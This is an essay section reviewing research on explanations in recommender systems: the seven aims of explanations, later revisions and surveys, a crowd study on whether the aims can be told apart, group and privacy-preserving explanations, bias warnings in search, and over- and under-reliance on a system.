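In a lecture slide on "too much" trust, Tintarev reports more striking numbers, with people right 94% of the time when the system was right and wrong 75% of the time when it was wrong. The slide doesn't specify the task or the kind of explanation, and neither figure appears in the written results of the two papers. The figures don't fit the stock study, where people agreed with correct, confident predictions only 46% of the time with colours and 55% with rules. They could describe one condition of the digit study, but which one is unclear, so the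 papers' results are safer to rely on.

Discussing the digit and review tasks, Cau and colleagues suggest using persuasion deliberately. Designers could choose explanations that encourage people to follow a system's predictions when those made at a given level of confidence are usually accurate, and explanations that make people more critical when they are often wrong. The researchers accept that persuasive explanations would lead to more mistakes whenever an accurate system was wrong, but expect this to be rare. Their argument is much like Tintarev and Masthoff's defence of slanted explanations and has the same weakness, because people who follow wrong advice have been given extra reasons to do so.

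A simpler approach would be to tell users when a prediction is uncertain, but they don't always welcome this. Sean McNee and colleagues found that existing MovieLens users became less satisfied with the site after seeing how certain its predictions were, although experienced users found the information more valuable than new users did. Tintarev and Masthoff discussed a similar display with 23 people in three focus groups. Many found it confusing and didn't know how to use it, or felt that the system shouldn't make uncertain predictions at all.

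## Have the seven aims held up, and how has the research changed?

The seven aims are still in use, and their definitions have hardly changed. In her 2023 lecture, Tintarev showed the definitions word for word as she and Masthoff had published them in 2012. Other researchers have added aims, split some up and asked whether users can tell the aims apart. Tintarev and Masthoff have become more interested in who reads an explanation, and in recommendations more complicated than one film for one viewer.

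### The first two handbook chapters

Tintarev and Masthoff wrote the chapter on explanations for all three editions of the *Recommender Systems Handbook*. The first version, *Designing and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2011), has longer definitions of the aims and discusses how evaluation results can depend on how a system presents its recommendations and lets users respond to them.

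A camera recommender by Kevin McCarthy and colleagues shows why the response matters. Next to a suggested camera, it displayed phrases describing alternatives, such as "more memory but heavier", and users could select a phrase to see the matching cameras. The phrases explained the range of products and let users ask for something else. McCarthy's group took frequent use of the phrases as a sign that they were effective. Tintarev and Masthoff object that frequent use shows the phrases helped people choose, but not that people were happy with the camera afterwards.

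The 2015 chapter relates several styles of explanation to the algorithms behind them, though a shop can use any of these styles whatever algorithm its software runs. "Customers who bought this item also bought…" suggests collaborative filtering, while "You liked *The Apartment*, another Wilder comedy" suggests a content-based system. A system that weighs a user's requirements might tell her that a camera is the lightest one within her budget, and one that uses demographic data might tell her that a film is popular with people her age.

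That chapter ended with open questions about social recommendations and serendipity, which means suggesting things that users like but would not have looked for. Such suggestions are hard to explain by pointing to a user's past choices. For example, "because you like comedies" doesn't explain why a service recommended a documentary to someone who watches only comedies.

### How others revised the list

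Ingrid Nunes and Dietmar Jannach's review of 217 studies, first published in 2017, shows that researchers had covered the aims unevenly. Among the papers that proposed new tools or techniques, transparency was the most common purpose for explanations, followed by effectiveness. About 65% of these papers addressed only one purpose. In another 11%, Nunes and Jannach couldn't find any sentence saying what the explanations were for.

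Many of the papers were older than the list of seven aims, so this doesn't show that researchers ignored it. The review also covered much more than modern recommenders. About two thirds of the systems relied on hand-built knowledge, such as the rules of a medical expert system, and an obvious way to explain such a system is to print the rules it followed. This probably explains part of transparency's lead.

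The evidence was limited, despite the number of papers. Only 40 of about 190 papers with a new tool or technique included any evaluation beyond a toy example. None of the user studies that Nunes and Jannach analysed focused on scrutability, although Ahn and colleagues' experiment with editable news profiles shows that scrutability can be studied with users.

To sort the papers, Nunes and Jannach added two purposes from Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe's 1980s work on expert systems. These were education, which means helping users learn something from the system, and debugging, which means helping them notice its defects. They also split satisfaction into ease of use, enjoyment and usefulness, because these can conflict. For example, extra information may be useful but make a page harder to use.

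Their larger change was to arrange the aims in levels. For example, a shop that wants customers to come back needs them to feel confident in its advice, and effective explanations can help build that confidence. In this scheme, only effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness and transparency remain as purposes of the explanation itself. Trust and scrutability become qualities that users perceive in the system.

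The levels make it easier to see why a company would pay for explanations. Scrutability fits the levels badly, however, because whether users can correct a system depends on the system, not on their perception of it. Nunes and Jannach do distinguish transparency from perceived transparency. Cramer's museum study supports this distinction, since how well people felt they understood the recommender was unrelated to how well they actually understood it.

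Later surveys have kept the aims but not always the broad definition of an explanation. *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability* (2023), a survey of visual explanations, sorts the literature partly by aim. But it defines explainable recommendation as giving users the reason for a specific recommendation, which would leave out a plain description of a recommended film.

### Can people tell the aims apart?

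Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, tested all seven aims in one experiment. They asked people to describe the films they liked and disliked. Then 702 paid online crowd workers recommended films to these people as if to a friend about to board a plane with a limited choice of films.

Each worker also wrote a short explanation with one assigned aim. Workers assigned persuasiveness had to try to convince the friend to watch the film. Those assigned scrutability had to highlight their own assumptions so that the friend could correct them. The workers wrote 7,340 explanations, and others voted for the best ones.

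Finally, 107 of the people who had described their tastes gave valid ratings of the winning explanations. For each aim, they used four-point scales to rate a positive statement, such as "makes me want to watch this movie", and a negative one. They also rated a neutral synopsis from a search engine. One version of the survey showed a single film at a time, and the other showed three together.

Ratings for all seven aims were at least moderately correlated. The correlations were stronger among persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency, especially between effectiveness and efficiency. Transparency and scrutability were less closely correlated with these five and with each other.

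Explanations written for a particular aim were not reliably the best at achieving it. The table shows average scores from the single-film version, each based on 26 to 33 ratings.

| Aim measured | Explanations written for that aim | Neutral synopsis | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | 2.86 | 3.12 | 3.27 (written for effectiveness) |
| Trust | 2.76* | 3.24 | 3.25 (written for effectiveness) |
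| Satisfaction | 2.95 | 3.00 | 3.07 (written for transparency) |
| Effectiveness | 3.12 | 3.16 | 3.16 (synopsis) |
| Efficiency | 2.98 | 3.05 | 3.20 (written for transparency) |
| Transparency | 3.20 | 2.76* | 3.37 (written for effectiveness) |
| Scrutability | 2.77* | 2.98 | 3.15 (written for transparency) |

*Significantly lower than the highest average.

No group of explanations scored highest on the aim it was meant to serve, and the same was true when people saw three films together. Explanations meant to win trust had the lowest trust score in the version of the survey shown in the table. Most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but asking for a helpful or candid explanation seems to work at least as well as asking for a trustworthy one.

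The synopsis did about as well as the best explanations on everything except transparency. This fits Tintarev and Masthoff's view that a description of the item can achieve much of what an explanation is meant to, and their finding that personalisation doesn't necessarily help. But the comparison was a little unfair to the crowd workers. Professionals usually write such synopses, and the ones used here could be up to 500 characters long. Each person's synopsis was also for the film that the most workers had recommended, excluding films already in that person's survey. People gave explanations much higher scores when they liked the recommended film, so the synopsis may have scored higher partly because its film was better chosen.

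Balog and Radlinski suggest that it may be enough to measure satisfaction, transparency and scrutability instead of all seven aims. This is reasonable advice for a short questionnaire, but it doesn't mean that the other four aims are the same as satisfaction.

The main problem is that the survey measured impressions. Participants judged whether an explanation "helps me to determine how well I will like this movie", but nobody watched the film and rated it again. The survey therefore can't show whether persuasive explanations lead to worse choices. Participants had already seen about half of the films, which makes their answers even harder to interpret as evidence about decisions.

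Eight years earlier, Tintarev and Masthoff had warned that answers to an almost identical statement may reflect satisfaction or persuasiveness. The correlations are consistent with this warning. In their camera experiment, people preferred the personalised explanations but got a less accurate impression of the cameras from them. A questionnaire like Balog and Radlinski's could easily have missed this conflict, because the participants had no reason to think that the explanations they liked were misleading them.

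Even if two real outcomes were strongly correlated, they would still be separate aims. Pupils who do well in maths tend to do well in French, but a school still has to teach both. Similarly, good writing may improve an explanation in several ways at once, but a designer may still have to choose between a quick explanation and a complete one.

The separation of scrutability also needs some care. Its positive and negative statements agreed with each other less well than those for the other aims, with a reliability of 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Noisy measures correlate less, roughly according to this formula:

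observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Scrutability had a reliability of 0.67 and satisfaction 0.81, so even if the two were identical, their scores would correlate at only about √(0.67 × 0.81) = 0.74. Some of scrutability's apparent independence may be noise. Noise can't explain the result for transparency, whose reliability of 0.80 was about the same as satisfaction's.

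People also had no recommender to correct, even though the survey asked whether an explanation would let them give feedback on how well it had understood their preferences. One of the winning explanations for scrutability recommended *Moneyball* because the person seemed to like feel-good films with likeable characters. It states an assumption, but so would most explanations that mention someone's taste.

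Automatic scoring won't solve these problems by itself. Software can compare a generated explanation with one written by a person, but similar wording doesn't show that the explanation helped anyone decide. If developers instead train a language model to predict people's ratings of explanations, it will probably reproduce the overlap between the aims that Balog and Radlinski found. Such a model could make it easier to measure whether people like an explanation, but to test effectiveness, researchers would still need to check what people thought of the item afterwards.

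### From "why?" to "to whom?"

*Beyond Explaining Single Item Recommendations* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2022), written for the third edition of the handbook, still focuses on what makes an explanation good but covers a wider range of users and situations. It describes explanations on three levels: the individual user, contextualisation and self-actualisation. These closely resemble the levels in the framework for news recommenders in *Reading News with a Purpose* (Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues, 2019), which Tintarev co-wrote.

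Suppose a newspaper's website recommends articles to someone who mostly reads about politics. On the individual level, it could show her how many articles she read on each topic last month. For contextualisation, it would show these figures next to the average reader's. For self-actualisation, she would choose a goal, such as broadening her horizons, and the site would help her find topics that suit it. Sullivan and colleagues warn that comparing people with other readers may nudge them towards the average.

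Self-actualisation also makes a good decision harder to define. The rating gap tests whether someone correctly predicted how much she would like an item, but a reader who wants to understand her political opponents may dislike an article and still be glad she read it.

Sullivan and colleagues tested part of the third level with 58 people in the United States, using data from the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Each participant looked at four real readers' profiles, picked the one closest to their own interests, and saw a map of the topics in it. They then chose three topics to explore for each of two goals, "Broaden your Horizons" and "Discover the Unexplored". The second goal was meant to take people further from their usual reading.

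People chose less familiar topics for "Discover the Unexplored", and the difference was statistically significant but tiny, with average familiarity scores of 1.00 and 1.01. The scores are also puzzling, because the researchers define familiarity as the share of a topic's articles that the user has read, which can't exceed 1. The goal made no significant difference to how similar the chosen topics were to the reader's existing interests. Participants also worked from someone else's profile and never read the articles, so the study is only weak evidence that stating a goal changes what people read.

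The 2022 chapter has a section on personal and situational characteristics that influence how effective an explanation is. One personal characteristic is expertise. In *Interactive and adaptive explanation interfaces for recommender systems*, Tintarev (2023) summarised her work with Yucheng Jin and Katrien Verbert on music recommenders that let users adjust their profile, the algorithm's settings or the list of songs. People with more expertise benefited more from these complex controls. But the controls did not increase mental effort, and people accepted more of the recommendations, so it may not be right to hide them from people with less expertise.

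#### Groups and privacy

One situational characteristic is whether the user is alone. Najafian's (2023) doctoral thesis, *User Modeling for Privacy-preserving Explanations in Group Recommendations*, which Tintarev co-supervised, gives the example of colleagues choosing a restaurant on a business trip. One eats halal food, another follows a diet for an autoimmune condition and a third wants somewhere cheap.

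A group recommender needs a rule for combining its members' preferences. Suppose three people give one restaurant 9, 9 and 3 out of 10, and another 6, 6 and 6. Averaging favours the first, 7 to 6, but the person who gave it a 3 may want to know why the group is going there. The system could explain that the other two love the place and that the next choice will favour her.

An explanation could also embarrass someone. "We left out the steakhouse because Anna can't afford it" might be transparent and might help the others accept the decision, but Anna may not want them to know. None of the seven aims covers this harm.

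Najafian at first expected the rule for combining preferences to be the main thing to explain. In a series of experiments, mostly on tourism, Najafian found that privacy and the make-up of the group mattered much more, including how close its members are and whether someone's preferences differ from the majority's. The thesis therefore ends with a model that uses characteristics of the person and the situation to predict what someone is willing to disclose. This is very different from choosing one best explanation, because the same sentence might be fine among close friends but unwelcome among colleagues.

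Groups and playlist listeners often need several recommendations in a row. The TU Delft project *ExplaiNing SeqUences in REcommendations* is about sequences that contain both surprises and trade-offs. Listeners can't learn from an explanation of a single song that it is there to lead from quiet music to dance music, or that one friend's favourite comes next because another friend chose the last two.

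#### Debated topics

In the studies so far, a good explanation helped people get what they wanted. Tintarev's work on bias addresses the concern that people sometimes want the wrong thing. For example, when searching for information on a disputed question, they tend to choose results that confirm what they already believe.

In 2021, Alisa Rieger, Tintarev and colleagues tried to reduce this by putting warnings on search results that might reinforce the user's opinion. Users had to take an extra step to view them. According to Tintarev's lecture, the targeted warnings reduced clicks. But the extra step also worked well on randomly chosen results, which suggests that much of the effect came from the inconvenience rather than from users reconsidering their bias.

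Tintarev acknowledged that this makes the method easy to misuse, since a search engine could use it to steer people away from any result. She pointed to "boosting" as an alternative, which means teaching people to recognise the problem themselves. Boosting would preserve their autonomy and might have longer-lasting effects.

A search engine must identify which side each result is on before it can warn people about one-sided results. For a 2023 study, Tim Draws, Tintarev and colleagues used software to classify search results as for, against or neutral on a debated topic such as intellectual property rights. They showed people explanations of equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications and asked them to guess what the software had predicted.

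This is a better test of transparency than asking people whether they feel they understand. It also separates understanding from agreement, because someone can correctly guess that the software called a text neutral and still think it was wrong. Tintarev reported that people's accuracy depended on the classification model, and that some combinations of model and explanation worked better than others, so a method for generating explanations may be clear with one model and confusing with another. She also noted that the study covered transparency but not scrutability, so people who spotted a mistake had no way to correct it.

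#### Relying on the system too much or too little

The 2022 chapter's open questions also include over-reliance and under-reliance. In Tintarev's experiments with Cau, similar-looking digits led people to over-rely on the system and accept a wrong answer. Under-reliance means rejecting good advice. For example, a viewer might reject a film she would have loved because the explanation mentions an actor she dislikes, even though he appears only briefly.

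Both mistakes show a weakness in the original list. Under the aim of trust, an explanation succeeds even if it gives people confidence in a bad recommender. In her lecture, Tintarev asked what "appropriate trust" would be. One answer is that confidence should rise when the system is right and fall when it is wrong. Researchers can't measure this with a questionnaire about trust unless they also know how good the recommendations were.
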